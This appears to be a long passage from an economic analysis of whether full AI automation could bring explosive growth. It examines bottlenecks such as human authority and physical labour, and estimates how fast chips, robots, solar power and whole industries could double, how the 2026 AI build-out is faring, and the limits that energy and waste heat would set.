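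A better candidate is human authority. *What will remain for people to do*, an essay about a world with AGI, gives three reasons why people might keep some work. They might still be relatively good at it even if machines were better at everything, customers might prefer them, and some decisions might need human moral judgement. The first would give people work, but machines could do that work too. The third could matter more, because most people would probably want a person to have the final say over a prison sentence or a war.

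Shulman thinks managers would be among the first people companies would want to replace, because they earn so much and their decisions affect everyone else's work. If rules required a human decision, someone could approve whatever the AI recommended, much as chief executives and politicians already sign documents their staff wrote.

Someone who spends ten minutes on each decision, enough to make approval real, can approve about 12,000 in a working year. If the number of decisions doubled annually, after ten years the same person would have 0.6 seconds for each. A company could grow slowly, let approval become a formality, or ask people to decide only on general policy, as shareholders do now. Competition would push companies away from growing slowly unless the law applied to all of them. Human authority could therefore seriously limit growth, but only if people insisted on examining individual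 decisions and could make everyone else do the same.

### People as hands for artificial minds

The last candidate is physical work. This case drops part of the premise, since it assumes that AI can do all thinking while robots remain clumsy. In Shulman's account, AI would see and hear through phones, and workers would do the physical tasks. He points out that most wages don't pay for lifting and moving things. An AI helped by somebody with much less training could do a great deal of an engineer's or doctor's work.

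Shulman thinks this arrangement could also shorten the wait for robots. Chip companies such as TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, struggle to expand quickly because they need people with rare skills that take years to learn. An AI could give each new worker a top engineer's instructions as they built chip factories and robot plants. The robots would then take over the manual work. Manual work would remain a permanent limit only if today's robots were already close to the best that anyone can make, which he considers unlikely given how much robots have improved and how well animals move.

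Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds physical bottlenecks to Restrepo's model. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as picking up a cup, can take far more computing than tasks they find hard, such as mathematics. If some essential physical task can never be automated, output in Bara's model grows at

(1 − b) × growth of computing + b × (growth of workers + growth of output per worker)

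where b is the weight of physical work in production. These are continuous growth rates. If b is a half, and neither the number of workers nor their physical productivity grows, output grows by 30% a year when computing grows by 69%. Workers also keep half of all income, instead of the vanishing share that Restrepo predicts.

In this model, growth can be explosive even if the economy always needs human physical labor. This assumes that extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of that labor, which means σ is exactly 1. If σ is well below 1, as Jones and Tonetti estimate, the economy would reach a ceiling a few times its present size.

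In Bara's numerical example, AI can take over thinking after about 11.5 years and physical work after 92. The second figure depends on a unit error. Bara uses 10²² operations as the world's computing for a whole year, but the underlying estimate is per second, so the annual figure should be about 31.5 million times larger. With that corrected, computers could do all the physical work in the example within about six years. But the example has only half a million full-time workers. Computers could do the physical work of a world workforce of 3.5 billion after about 50 years if computing grew by 22% a year, as Bara assumes, or after about ten if it grew 2.6-fold a year, as it recently has.

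Even these dates may be too late, because Bara allows about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for one physical worker. That is more than the usual estimates for a human brain, which both thinks and moves a body. But the calculation covers only computing, and somebody would still have to build billions of robot bodies.

### Why measured growth could lag behind production

People might also get far more goods without GDP rising to match. Statisticians calculate real growth by averaging the growth of each good and service, weighted by how much people spend on it. A growth economist who reviewed Davidson's 2021 report gave the example of refrigerators. Factories have become very good at making them, but people don't keep buying more. They spend the money on holidays, surgery or classes instead, as the Baumol effect predicts. Partly for this reason, the economist put the chance of explosive growth in output close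 to zero, even if AI could replace people in every task.

Davidson replied that the average person in the world earns about a sixth of what the average American does, so output could rise sixfold before everyone had what Americans already buy. The economist agreed that this was a good point and allowed that productivity might rise 100-fold or 1,000-fold before demand stopped it. At 30% a year, a hundredfold increase takes about 18 years and a thousandfold increase about 26, which leaves plenty of room for a period of explosive growth.

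Suppose machine output doubles each year and human service doesn't grow at all. If machine-made goods receive a share m of spending, measured output grows each year by a factor of about 2^m, which is 1.3 when m is 38%. Human service would therefore have to take more than 62% of all spending, including investment, to bring growth below the explosive threshold. An economy that put 38% of its income into machines would pass the threshold even if consumption didn't grow. People would need a reason to keep building machines they had little personal use for, but competition for wealth or military power could provide one.

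New goods make growth even harder to measure. A good that didn't exist last year has no earlier price for a price index to use, so the benefit of its arrival is easy to miss. Trammell told Epoch AI that new goods also tend to be expensive and take up little spending at first. Their share of spending rises as they get cheaper, then falls once people have plenty. If GDP always consists mostly of goods in the middle of this process, measured growth may stay moderate while older goods become almost free, even after machines can do everything.

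Trammell goes further and says that real GDP "is not a quantity". He imagines two versions of the United States that are identical in 1950 and again in 2025, but in one of them the iPhone arrives in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. Their measured growth over the 75 years can differ, because each good counts according to how much people were spending on it when its production grew. Unless everybody has the same unchanging tastes and divides their budget the same way at every income, any growth figure is possible, given the right order of events. His interviewer, Anson Ho, replied that physics also has quantities that depend on the path taken, such as the work done in moving an object.

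Trammell still thinks growth will more likely than not reach about ten times its present rate within 50 years, even allowing for the chance that the AI never arrives. He would find it strange if measurement problems kept measured growth near today's rate indefinitely, but he thinks they could plausibly hide a transformation for a while. While it was hidden, mines, power stations and chip factories could be multiplying regardless of what consumers bought. Shulman is mainly interested in this industrial growth, because it determines military strength. A government worried about a rival would learn more from the rival's output of electricity and drones than from its GDP.

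## How quickly machines could build more machines

If machines did all the work, the economy could grow only as fast as its equipment could make more equipment. Robots that assemble robots would be a small part of that equipment. Each doubling of the economy would also take twice as many mines, smelters, power stations, chip factories and lorries, and twice as many of the machines that make them. The formula that links growth to the saving rate adds all of this up in dollars of capital, so it can't show which part would take longest to copy.

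Shulman expects doublings within months, based on four benchmarks: living things, computer chips, industrial robots and solar panels. They measure different things, and some are only weak evidence of how fast a whole economy could grow.

### Living things

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman says that cyanobacteria, microbes that live on sunlight, can double in as little as 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days. Fruit flies can multiply a hundredfold in a few weeks. If that takes four weeks, the population doubles about every four days. Each new fly has a working body and a small nervous system.

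But a colony of fruit flies relies on something else to supply its food, whereas an economy has to reproduce its whole supply chain. Cyanobacteria come closer because they collect their own energy, though Shulman conceded on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it is hard to keep them in ideal conditions and to get the product out of the water. Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, adds in *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* that algae can't generate electricity, form large solid structures or carry energy over long distances. So organisms prove that complicated matter can copy itself in days, but they are little evidence of how fast machines made of steel and silicon could do it.

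Wiblin objects that bigger and more complicated organisms double more slowly. The human population grows by about 4% a year at best, doubling every 18 years, and an economy with millions of products may be more like a large animal than a microbe. Shulman accepts the trend but thinks it mostly reflects problems machines wouldn't have. Wild animals spend much of their energy finding food, while a farm chicken with unlimited feed grows much larger than a wild adult within six weeks. People also need years to learn, whereas trained software can simply be copied.

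The point about learning is strong. The chicken is a weaker example, because young hens take about five months to start laying, which limits how fast a farmer can expand a flock. An economy needs fast reproduction as well as fast individual growth.

### What a chip can earn

An H100 chip costs about $30,000. If it does a professional's work at $100 an hour, it earns that back in 300 hours, or twelve and a half days. This is its payback time, the time a machine must run to earn or generate what it took to make it.

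The payback time is 300 hours only while the work still sells for $100 an hour. It would be 125 days at $10 an hour and nearly three and a half years at $1. If the middle estimate of the brain's computing is right, each artificial worker needs ten chips, and the payback time at $100 an hour rises to 3,000 hours.

After two weeks, a chip would have earned its owner enough to buy another, but a factory would still have to make it, so a two-week payback doesn't mean that the world's stock of chips could double in two weeks. Shulman uses the payback figure to show how much more than today's price buyers could afford to pay for faster production. To estimate how much more they would have to pay, he uses figures for TSMC, which had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion.

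TSMC normally recovers the cost of its plant over many years. To double its output in one year it would need a second set, and if that year's sales had to pay for it, prices would have to rise by a factor of

($70 billion + $100 billion) / $70 billion ≈ 2.4

This figure is rough. Today's prices already include some depreciation and profit, and sales would rise during the year as new plant opened, so the true factor could be nearer 2. But companies usually record plant at its value after depreciation, so a new set would probably cost more than $100 billion. At $200 billion the factor would be 3.9.

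Faster doubling is more expensive because the cost of the same plant is spread over fewer sales. The table overstates the increase because it applies the $100 billion figure to the whole price of an H100, much of which is Nvidia's profit and design costs.

| Chip output doubles every | Prices multiply by | Price of a $30,000 chip | Payback time at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2.4 | $73,000 | 30 days |
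| 6 months | 3.9 | $116,000 | 48 days |
| 3 months | 6.7 | $201,000 | 84 days |
| Month | 18 | $544,000 | 227 days |

A chip would earn back its price before the next doubling in every row except the last. TSMC's accounts are therefore compatible with doubling every three months if skilled work keeps its present price, but not with doubling every month. With yearly doubling, the price of the chip's work could fall much further, to about $8 an hour, and a $73,000 chip would still earn back its price within the year.

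But the calculation covers only TSMC. ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, and its suppliers would have to double their plants too. Shulman gave Patel a more general version of the argument. A company that would normally use a factory for ten years would have to recover most of the factory's cost in the first year, so the capital cost per product would rise about tenfold. He thinks mass production, better designs and the disappearance of wages could offset the increase.

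The increase is about sevenfold, slightly less than tenfold. In an economy that doubles every year, the average piece of equipment is about 1.4 years old, so owners can spread its cost over roughly 1.4 years of output.

### Robots and their gears

Shulman puts the price of an industrial robot at $50,000 to $100,000 and thinks that one with good enough software could replace several factory workers. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) imagines a $30,000 humanoid robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour. It would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

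The $30,000 is a guess at what a humanoid robot would cost if it were mass-produced. Binder notes in *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* that humanoids now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, because companies make them in small numbers with a lot of custom engineering. At $300,000, the payback time would be 14 months, assuming the robot could do the job.

Factories limit robot production more than price does. Shulman told Patel that the car industry already processes enough material to make a billion human-sized robots a year. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 2026) gives a more detailed estimate that suggests far fewer. It finds that a robot factory could make about as many humanoids per square foot as a car factory makes cars. The world makes about 90 million vehicles a year, so converting every car plant would give roughly 80 million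 robots a year.

Parts would run short much sooner. A humanoid robot contains 20 to 40 reducers, precision gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The entire world supply of some types of reducer would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Robot makers built about 16,000 in 2025.

Denain and Rivière think reducer output could rise 10- to 30-fold in a rush, since the gears need far less precision than chips. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible. Ten million robots working day and night would work as many hours as about 44 million people, a little over 1% of the world's workforce. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build robots and assume that human engineers run everything, so their forecast covers how an expansion might start, not how fast it could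 go under this report's premise.

### Why power is slow to copy

A solar panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to generate the energy that went into making it. Shulman says the best panels do this in under a year, and thin-film panels in equatorial deserts in about two-thirds of a year. Unlike the chip's 300 hours, this is a physical limit. If payback takes a year, solar power can double no faster than about every eight months, even if all its electricity goes into making more solar power. If half goes to other uses, doubling takes about 17 months.

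Fast growth makes the limit stricter, because energy also goes into building the factories that make the panels. Analysts usually spread that energy over everything a factory will ever make, but a rapidly growing industry consists mostly of new factories. Binder writes the payback time as

P + C × g

where P is the payback time if the factories took no energy to build, C measures the energy in the factories, and g is the growth rate. Since growth can't exceed one divided by the payback time, the fastest possible growth satisfies

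g × (P + C × g) = 1

Binder applies this to a hypothetical solar power system designed for fast copying. Today's panels last about 25 years, and most of their mass protects them from the weather. The panels in this system would last one year and so need far less material. For a version with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, P is 10.4 days and C is 154 (in days squared). The system could double every 7 days if we ignored the factories, every 13 days if we included them, and every 16 days if we also included the time it takes to build them. Even with delays in transporting materials, Binder's estimates for several such designs range from about ten days to a month.

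That would support Shulman's view that energy production could eventually double every month, but the system exists only on paper. It relies on perovskite cells, a newer kind of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and Binder designed it with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Shulman argues more loosely from the price of solar panels, which has fallen from about $1,800 a watt in the 1950s to about $1, and he expects roughly another tenfold improvement. But the price can fall without panels taking less energy to make, and much of the past saving may have come from cheaper labour and larger factories.

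With existing technology, solar power has the longest payback time of the industries Binder compares. It takes 1.6 years when the calculation includes everything the industry buys, compared with about a month for machine tools and ten days for computing. An economy that ran on solar power could therefore double in about 17 months at best, while one that burned fossil fuels could double in about seven. If energy were free, doubling would take about five and a half months, because steel and machine tools would then limit growth.

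### Doubling every industry at once

Shulman points out that some companies that make complicated products have grown by 30% or 50% a year for many years, doubling every 1.7 to 2.6 years. But a car maker can grow by 50% a year while the steel industry hardly grows, and it can hire engineers whom other companies trained. If every company tried to grow that fast, there would be too few engineers and too little steel. Under the premise, AI can do the engineers' work, but steel output would still have to double.

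Binder's calculation includes the steel mills. It uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, such as the aluminium that goes into aircraft and the electricity that goes into aluminium. Binder combined the 2017 tables, which cover about 400 industries, with data on the equipment each industry owns, and replaced the workers with robots and data centres. He then calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together, using a method going back to the mathematician John von Neumann. The calculation measures physical output, so it avoids the problems of measuring GDP.

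| What Binder assumes | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Today's methods, factories running at the hours they could manage in an emergency, everything reinvested | 1.2 years |
| The same, but people consume part of the output | 2.2 years |
| Today's methods, factories that never stop, everything reinvested | 9 months |
| Methods that suit cheap robot labour, everything reinvested | 4 to 8 months |

The last row comes from *The AI industrial explosion, part 3*, in which Binder drops the assumption that factories keep working as they do now. Companies could do without offices, canteens and vehicle cabs. They could build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because a 30-year lifespan adds little value when the economy doubles every year. They could also return to older methods, because machinery limits growth once labour is cheap. A steel mill in 1947, for example, needed more workers than a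 modern one but less machinery per ton.

All four rows describe an economy that already specialises in making machines. The American economy mostly makes consumer goods and services, so it would first have to shift towards making machines. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 2*, Binder estimates how quickly energy output could double from today's level without living standards falling, and focuses on energy because everything else needs it. The first doubling takes four to five years for most plausible combinations of saving and construction time. In one typical case it takes 4.3 years, and the next doubling takes 2.3.

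These correspond to growth of about 17% and 35% a year, so even full automation wouldn't bring explosive growth in energy output until after the first doubling. Output of machinery and metals would grow much faster from the start, because the United States now makes little of them compared with what rapid growth would need. Tearing down shops and offices for their materials would save a few months at most.

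Binder says that a doubling time of about a year agrees with earlier estimates, including Hanson's 2001 model, work by Trammell and Korinek, and a 2025 study by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because Hanson's 18-month doubling came mostly from falling computer prices, which Binder's calculation leaves out. The researchers have also probably influenced one another, since Davidson commented on Binder's drafts and the project began with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the organisation where Binder works.

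Advanced chips may be the biggest gap in the calculation. The tables, which date from before the boom in AI hardware, put them in the same category as ordinary chips. One commenter argued that the most advanced chip factories are so complicated and slow to build that extra money might not speed them up enough. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs and that companies could make up for long waits by building more factories at once, but admitted not having studied the question in detail. Binder also uses the low estimate of the brain's computing power, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If computing and robots both cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in a little over two years with factories running at today's hours.

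### What wartime shows

Wars show what happens when governments and companies suddenly want far more of a complicated product. Denain and Rivière collected six cases and compared annual growth before and after the shock. The last column gives doubling times calculated from their figures.

| Product | Yearly output multiplied by, before | After | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
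| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 16 months |

Factories staffed by people have doubled their output of complicated machines in six to eight months and kept growing for years. But the United States didn't double its whole economy every six months in the 1940s. It made tanks in car factories and did without new cars. These cases are good evidence about the early stage of a machine economy, when robot makers could take over other industries' buildings, metal and workers. They are much weaker evidence about later stages, when little would be left to take over.

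### Factories that take years and processes that can't be hurried

Wiblin objects that chip factories take years to build, however good the advice on building them. Shulman answers that chip companies now expand far more slowly than they could, because a factory is a huge loss if demand falls. In 2023, TSMC expected AI's share of its revenue to rise from 6% to somewhere in the teens within five years, which Shulman thought was too low. The fear of falling demand would matter much less in an economy where new chips paid for themselves in weeks. Training staff also causes delays, but AI that already matched the most productive people would remove them.

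Factories would still have to be built. Tesla built its car factory in Shanghai in 168 days and was making trial cars within eight months of breaking ground. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is about the best a Chinese company can do for a new factory, while most Western countries take two years or more. Converting an existing plant is quicker in the West, and Ford switched one in Louisville from petrol to electric cars in eight to ten months. A chip factory takes longer because, after the machines are installed, engineers must keep adjusting the process until most of the chips work. Binder treats both that adjustment and the hardening of concrete as delays that even advanced AI can't eliminate.

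A simple formula shows how much such delays matter. If equipment could grow at rate a with no delay, and each new piece takes time τ (tau) to start working, the actual growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−g × τ)

If a is 1.5 per year, the economy would double every five and a half months. A six-month construction delay would stretch that to about nine months. If engineers made every machine twice as productive, the doubling time would fall to under three months without the delay, but only to about six months with it. Better machines therefore help less as growth speeds up, and shorter construction times help more.

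Shulman thinks the best objection to very fast growth is that some essential process might take a fixed amount of time, however many resources go into it. A factory might need a crystal that takes weeks to grow, or a new material might need a long test. He has looked for a process that would stop rapid growth and hasn't found one. In chemistry and materials science, researchers can run many experiments at once, and simulations can replace some of them, as when the AI system AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins.

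A fixed wait matters more the faster the economy doubles. Suppose a crystal takes a month to grow. In an economy that doubles every year, a manufacturer must start about 6% more crystals than it finishes to keep up with growth. If the economy doubles every month, the manufacturer must start twice as many as it finishes. As long as crystals can grow side by side, the wait increases the resources needed for growth but doesn't set a maximum speed. Experiments that must run one after another would still slow research, but the economy can keep doubling with existing methods while they run.

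The economist Benjamin Jones has raised the related problem that a new technology needs new infrastructure before it can do much. Electric cars, for instance, need charging points, which need stronger local power lines. If AI invented much faster than people do, the world might not be able to rebuild its infrastructure quickly enough to use the inventions.

This objection is stronger against gains from new inventions than against growth by copying, since Binder's one-year figure assumes no new inventions. Fast growth would also partly ease the problem. In an economy that doubles every year, at least half of all equipment is less than a year old, so a new design can spread widely without anyone scrapping the old one. Networks are an exception, because a new power line or railway usually has to work with what is already there.

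### The AI build-out in 2026

The current expansion of AI tests how fast industry can grow when money is plentiful. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the world's stock of servers with AI chips has grown 18-fold since 2020, doubling about every year and a half. The International Energy Agency tracks 93 large AI data centres, whose estimated capacity grew tenfold in 24 months to 17 gigawatts. That is a doubling every seven months, as fast as the wartime cases.

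Electricity use by all data centres grew by 17% in 2025, much more slowly than use by AI data centres, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects it to double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. The AI part grew quickly because it was small and could draw on an existing industry. It is now large enough to strain its suppliers. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) points out that five technology companies now invest more than the world spends on producing oil and gas. Yet the agency has barely changed the forecast it made in 2025 for data centres' electricity use in 2030, because equipment is in short supply.

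In April the IEA expected high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly, to stay scarce until at least the end of 2027. Its November outlook also reports shortages of advanced chip packaging and power equipment. It warns that planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than local grids can supply, so companies won't build all of them. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) reports that a renewable power plant takes one to five years to complete, about as long as some very large data centres, while work on transmission lines can take three to five times longer.

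The premise would remove some of these limits but not others. Memory and packaging are scarce partly because companies need skilled people and are wary of building too much. The premise removes the first reason and weakens the second, but a new memory factory would still take many months to build and adjust. Much of the wait for turbines and transformers is a queue for existing factories rather than production time, so it would shrink as robots built more factories.

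Grid connections and transmission lines are different, because much of the delay comes from planning, permits and local opposition. AI could write the applications in minutes, but it couldn't make a regulator or a landowner agree. Some companies already avoid the wait by generating power on site with modified jet engines, though turbine blades are now scarce too. In the fastest estimates, Binder assumes that AI eliminates the time spent on regulation, which would depend on governments.

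## How far growth could go before energy and heat stopped it

An economy that kept copying its mines, factories and power stations would eventually reach the Earth's physical limits. According to the introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview, the hardest limit to engineer around would be the rate at which the Earth can shed heat. Shulman estimates how far away the limit is by starting from sunlight.

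The Earth intercepts as much light as a flat disc of its own width would. Sunlight carries about 1,360 watts per square metre when it arrives, so the total is

π × (6.37 × 10⁶ m)² × 1,360 W/m² ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W

Shulman rounds the sunlight reaching Earth to 2 × 10¹⁷ watts and supposes people could harvest 5% to 10% of it. Five per cent is about 10¹⁶ watts, which gives his figure of a million watts per person. The world now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so the ceiling is 500 to 1,000 times present use.

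Shulman estimates that plants and algae store energy at a rate of about 10¹⁴ watts, only five times what people use. He attributes this low total to three problems: nutrients sink out of reach in most of the ocean, deserts lack water, and photosynthesis wastes most of the light. Machines could avoid all three, so he considers plants and algae a poor guide to how much energy machines could collect.

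### Ten doublings

A thousandfold increase in energy use is ten doublings. At a steady annual growth rate g, it takes ln 1,000 / ln(1 + g) years. The last column below shows how long energy use would take to match the Sun's entire output, which only an economy in space could do.

| Growth of energy use | Time to 1,000 times present use | Time to use the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 234 years | 1,030 years |
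| 15% a year | 49 years | 220 years |
| 30% a year | 26 years | 117 years |
| Doubling every year | 10 years | 44 years |
| Doubling every month | 10 months | 3.7 years |

The ceiling limits how long an explosion could last, but it doesn't prevent one from starting. An error in the ceiling matters little, because halving it removes only one doubling. The early doublings would probably be the slowest. In Binder's typical case, energy output takes 4.3 years to double, then 2.3 years to double again. If the other eight doublings took a year each, the economy would reach the ceiling in about 15 years.

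The economist Wim Naudé arrives at a similar date in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (2026). He expects growth at past rates to reach thermodynamic limits in less than 400 years. If an artificial superintelligence is invented, he expects growth to reach them within about 26 to 30 years of the invention.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu consider it "very unlikely" (a 1% to 10% chance) that physical limits would block explosive growth. Human energy use equals about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so the world could support 1,000 to 10,000 times as many workers at today's energy use per head. The upper figure would take all of that sunlight, and the limits they list don't include waste heat.

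They also think that computers on Earth could run 10¹⁷ virtual workers. At 20 watts each, those workers would need about 12 times the sunlight the Earth receives, so that number is possible only if computers become far more efficient than brains. But their main conclusion doesn't depend on that number, because even a hundredfold expansion would allow many years of explosive growth.

### Waste heat

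Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Burning coal or splitting uranium releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, so the Earth has to get warmer to radiate the extra heat into space. Using 10¹⁶ watts would release about 20 watts for each of the Earth's 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, compared with the roughly 4 watts per square metre trapped by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

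The effect is tiny today. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre, against 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. A simple energy balance gives the warming in °C from extra heat Q:

ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q / 238)^(1/4) − 1]

The Earth's average surface temperature is 288 kelvin, or 15°C, and it absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre. A warm body's radiation rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so its temperature rises with the fourth root of the power it radiates.

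The formula assumes that clouds, ice and water vapour stay as they are. Climate scientists usually estimate that once these have responded, a doubling of carbon dioxide warms the Earth by about 3°C, or 0.75°C for each extra watt per square metre. The last column applies that rate, which becomes less reliable as the warming grows.

| Energy from fuel | Heat added per square metre | Warming, simple formula | Warming with feedbacks |
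|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹³ W (today's use) | 0.04 W | 0.01°C | 0.03°C |
| 10¹⁵ W | 2 W | 0.6°C | 1.5°C |
| 10¹⁶ W | 20 W | 6°C | 15°C |

*Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) reports nearly the same warming from today's waste heat, 0.012°C. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, also leave out feedbacks and find 7°C of warming at 1.2 × 10¹⁶ watts and 12°C at 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts. They chose these temperatures because heat stress research suggests that people and other mammals could not cope with 7°C of warming in much of the tropics, or with 12°C over most of the planet.

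So an economy that ran on nuclear power or fossil fuels couldn't safely get near Shulman's ceiling. If people would accept no more than 1.5°C of extra warming, the table implies a limit of about 50 times present energy use, which growth of 30% a year would reach in 15 years. The oceans wouldn't delay the warming for long, since 10¹⁶ watts could heat their top 100 metres by about 2°C a year at first. Mullan and Haqq-Misra consider reflecting sunlight with particles in the upper air or mirrors in orbit. Cancelling 10¹⁶ watts would mean blocking about 8% of all sunlight, and each further doubling of energy use would double that share.

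Solar power heats the planet less, because the ground would have absorbed most of the light anyway. A panel adds heat only if it is darker than whatever it covers. For each watt of electricity, the extra heat is

(reflectivity of the surface − reflectivity of the panel) / efficiency of the panel

The table's figures are for solar panels that reflect 5% of the light and turn 25% into electricity, and for a nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity.

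| Source of one watt of electricity | Heat added to the Earth |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power station | 3 watts |
| Panel on desert that reflects 35% of sunlight | 1.2 watts |
| Panel on ocean that reflects 6% | 0.04 watts |

Published estimates for solar power tend to assume ideal panels. Mullan and Haqq-Misra find that a civilisation running entirely on solar power could use 6.9 × 10¹⁶ watts before the Earth warmed by 12°C, about three times the figure for fuels, but they assume perfectly black collectors that turn all the light into useful power. Balbi and Lingam acknowledge that similar assumptions make their own estimate a lower bound on the heating.

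The heat problem is therefore smallest on the ocean, which also has the most room. Sunlight at the surface averages just under 200 watts per square metre over day and night. Producing 10¹⁶ watts of electricity with 25% efficient panels would take about 200 million square kilometres, more than all the land on Earth. With the 40% to 50% efficiency Shulman thinks possible, it would take roughly 110 million, or nearly a third of the ocean. He adds that a very rich society might prefer to leave the oceans empty. Because heat affects everyone, he also imagines quotas on how much heat each country may release.

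### If energy use grew by 15% a year

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) think AI could bring these limits within a lifetime. Their paper, *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, assumes that energy demand grows by 15% a year with AI and 2% without it. At 15%, the world would reach the 12°C limit in 47 years, and waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years, when people would be using about 22,000 times as much energy as today.

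A new fuel wouldn't help. The oceans contain enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen that could power fusion reactors, to last 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use. If energy use grew by 15% a year, the deuterium would run out in less than 150 years, and the heat would be fatal well before then.

The arithmetic is sound, but 15% a year is a poor forecast for the world's total energy use, which grew by 2.14% a year between 1964 and 2024. Nachtrieb and Smith take the 15% from the recent growth of AI's electricity demand, which they put at 1.5% of the world total in 2024, though that share appears to cover all data centres. They get 67 years by applying the 15% rate to all energy use from the start. If only data centres grew by 15% a year, starting from their actual size, they would take a little over a century to produce the same heat. Nachtrieb and Smith do separate the two kinds of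 demand in a simulation, in which solar panels cover the Earth's land by about 2100.

They also admit that electricity prices, better chips and a shortage of training data could slow AI's growth. A small industry can grow at 15% for years by taking electricity from other users, but the whole world can't. Under the premise, though, 15% may be too low, because it means doubling every five years, which is slower than any of Binder's estimates for an economy of machines that has already shifted towards making more machines. Their calculation therefore supports the view that explosive growth would be short, but it gives no reason to think it wouldn't happen.

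### Limits that might come sooner

The economist Samuel Hammond doubts that growth would ever reach the physical ceiling, because of economic limits. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), Hammond expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but struggles to imagine 30% a year "on a sustained basis", even with cheap fusion.

Hammond mainly disputes the condition behind the forecasts of Davidson and of Erdil and Besiroglu, that doubling the machines must at least double output. If output falls even slightly short of doubling, growth eventually dies away. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on research to make up any shortfall, but Hammond expects the return on extra researchers to fall towards zero unless there is a major breakthrough. A better way to make pizza doesn't help make hamburgers, so gains in one business don't bring the same gains everywhere.

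Suppose Hammond is right and extra research adds nothing, and that, because of land, doubling the machines raises output by a factor of 2^0.95 instead of 2. As machines multiply a thousandfold, output per dollar of capital falls by 29%, since 1,000^(−0.05) is 0.71. Growth, which the earlier calculation put at 48% a year for tireless average workers, would slow to about 31% as the economy approached the energy ceiling. With an exponent of 0.9, it would slow to 19%. Diminishing returns matter less than Hammond suggests because the Earth has room for only about ten doublings of the machines. For growth to fade out before the energy ceiling, the exponent would have to be well below 1, or the machines would have to cost more than the earlier calculation assumes.

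Hammond also cites research by the economist Thomas Philippon, who found that productivity tends to rise by similar amounts each year rather than by similar percentages. The yearly amount jumps when a technology like electricity arrives. If AI follows this pattern, growth would speed up for a while and then subside as the economy caught up with the new technology. But Philippon's data come from economies where only people could do research or run factories, and AI that matched the most productive people could do this work too.

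Hammond adds that the faster growth became, the less time it would last. Shulman would agree, since the energy ceiling implies this. They disagree about how much richer the world would be when the rapid growth ended.

### More output from the same energy

Reaching the energy ceiling wouldn't necessarily stop economic growth, because people could produce more with each unit of energy, as they have for decades. Hammond puts average growth in world output at 3.5% a year, while energy use has grown by 2.14% a year since 1964. Output per unit of energy has therefore risen by about 1.3% a year, enough to double it in a little over 50 years.

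This evidence shows that output and energy use don't have to rise in step, but not that efficiency could sustain explosive growth. For that, output per unit of energy would have to rise by 30% a year, more than 20 times as fast as in the past. Some of the past gain came from richer countries buying more services and fewer heavy goods, a shift that can't continue indefinitely. An economy busy building factories and solar panels might instead use more energy per dollar of output.

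AI would raise output per unit of energy because thinking takes so little energy. The world now produces about 70 cents of output per kilowatt-hour, while a 20-watt mind paid $100 an hour would produce $5,000. But Shulman expects the energy supply to rise 100- or 1,000-fold while skilled thinking becomes millions of times more abundant, so that wage wouldn't last. People would then spend most of their money on things that need energy, and energy would limit growth. If people couldn't easily substitute cheap thinking for energy, total output would grow little faster than the energy supply.

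AI might also reduce the energy that people now waste. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, estimate that planning the best routes for the world's 40,000 largest ships would take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing and save tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. They expect similar savings across the economy but present no measurements to support this. They also warn that people usually respond to greater efficiency by using more, a tendency called the Jevons paradox.

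If the economy grew 3% a year on a fixed energy supply, people would have to get a thousand times as much value from each unit of energy after 234 years and a million times as much after 467. Perhaps better medicine, art and software could be worth that much, but we can't tell from the historical record.

### Land and minerals

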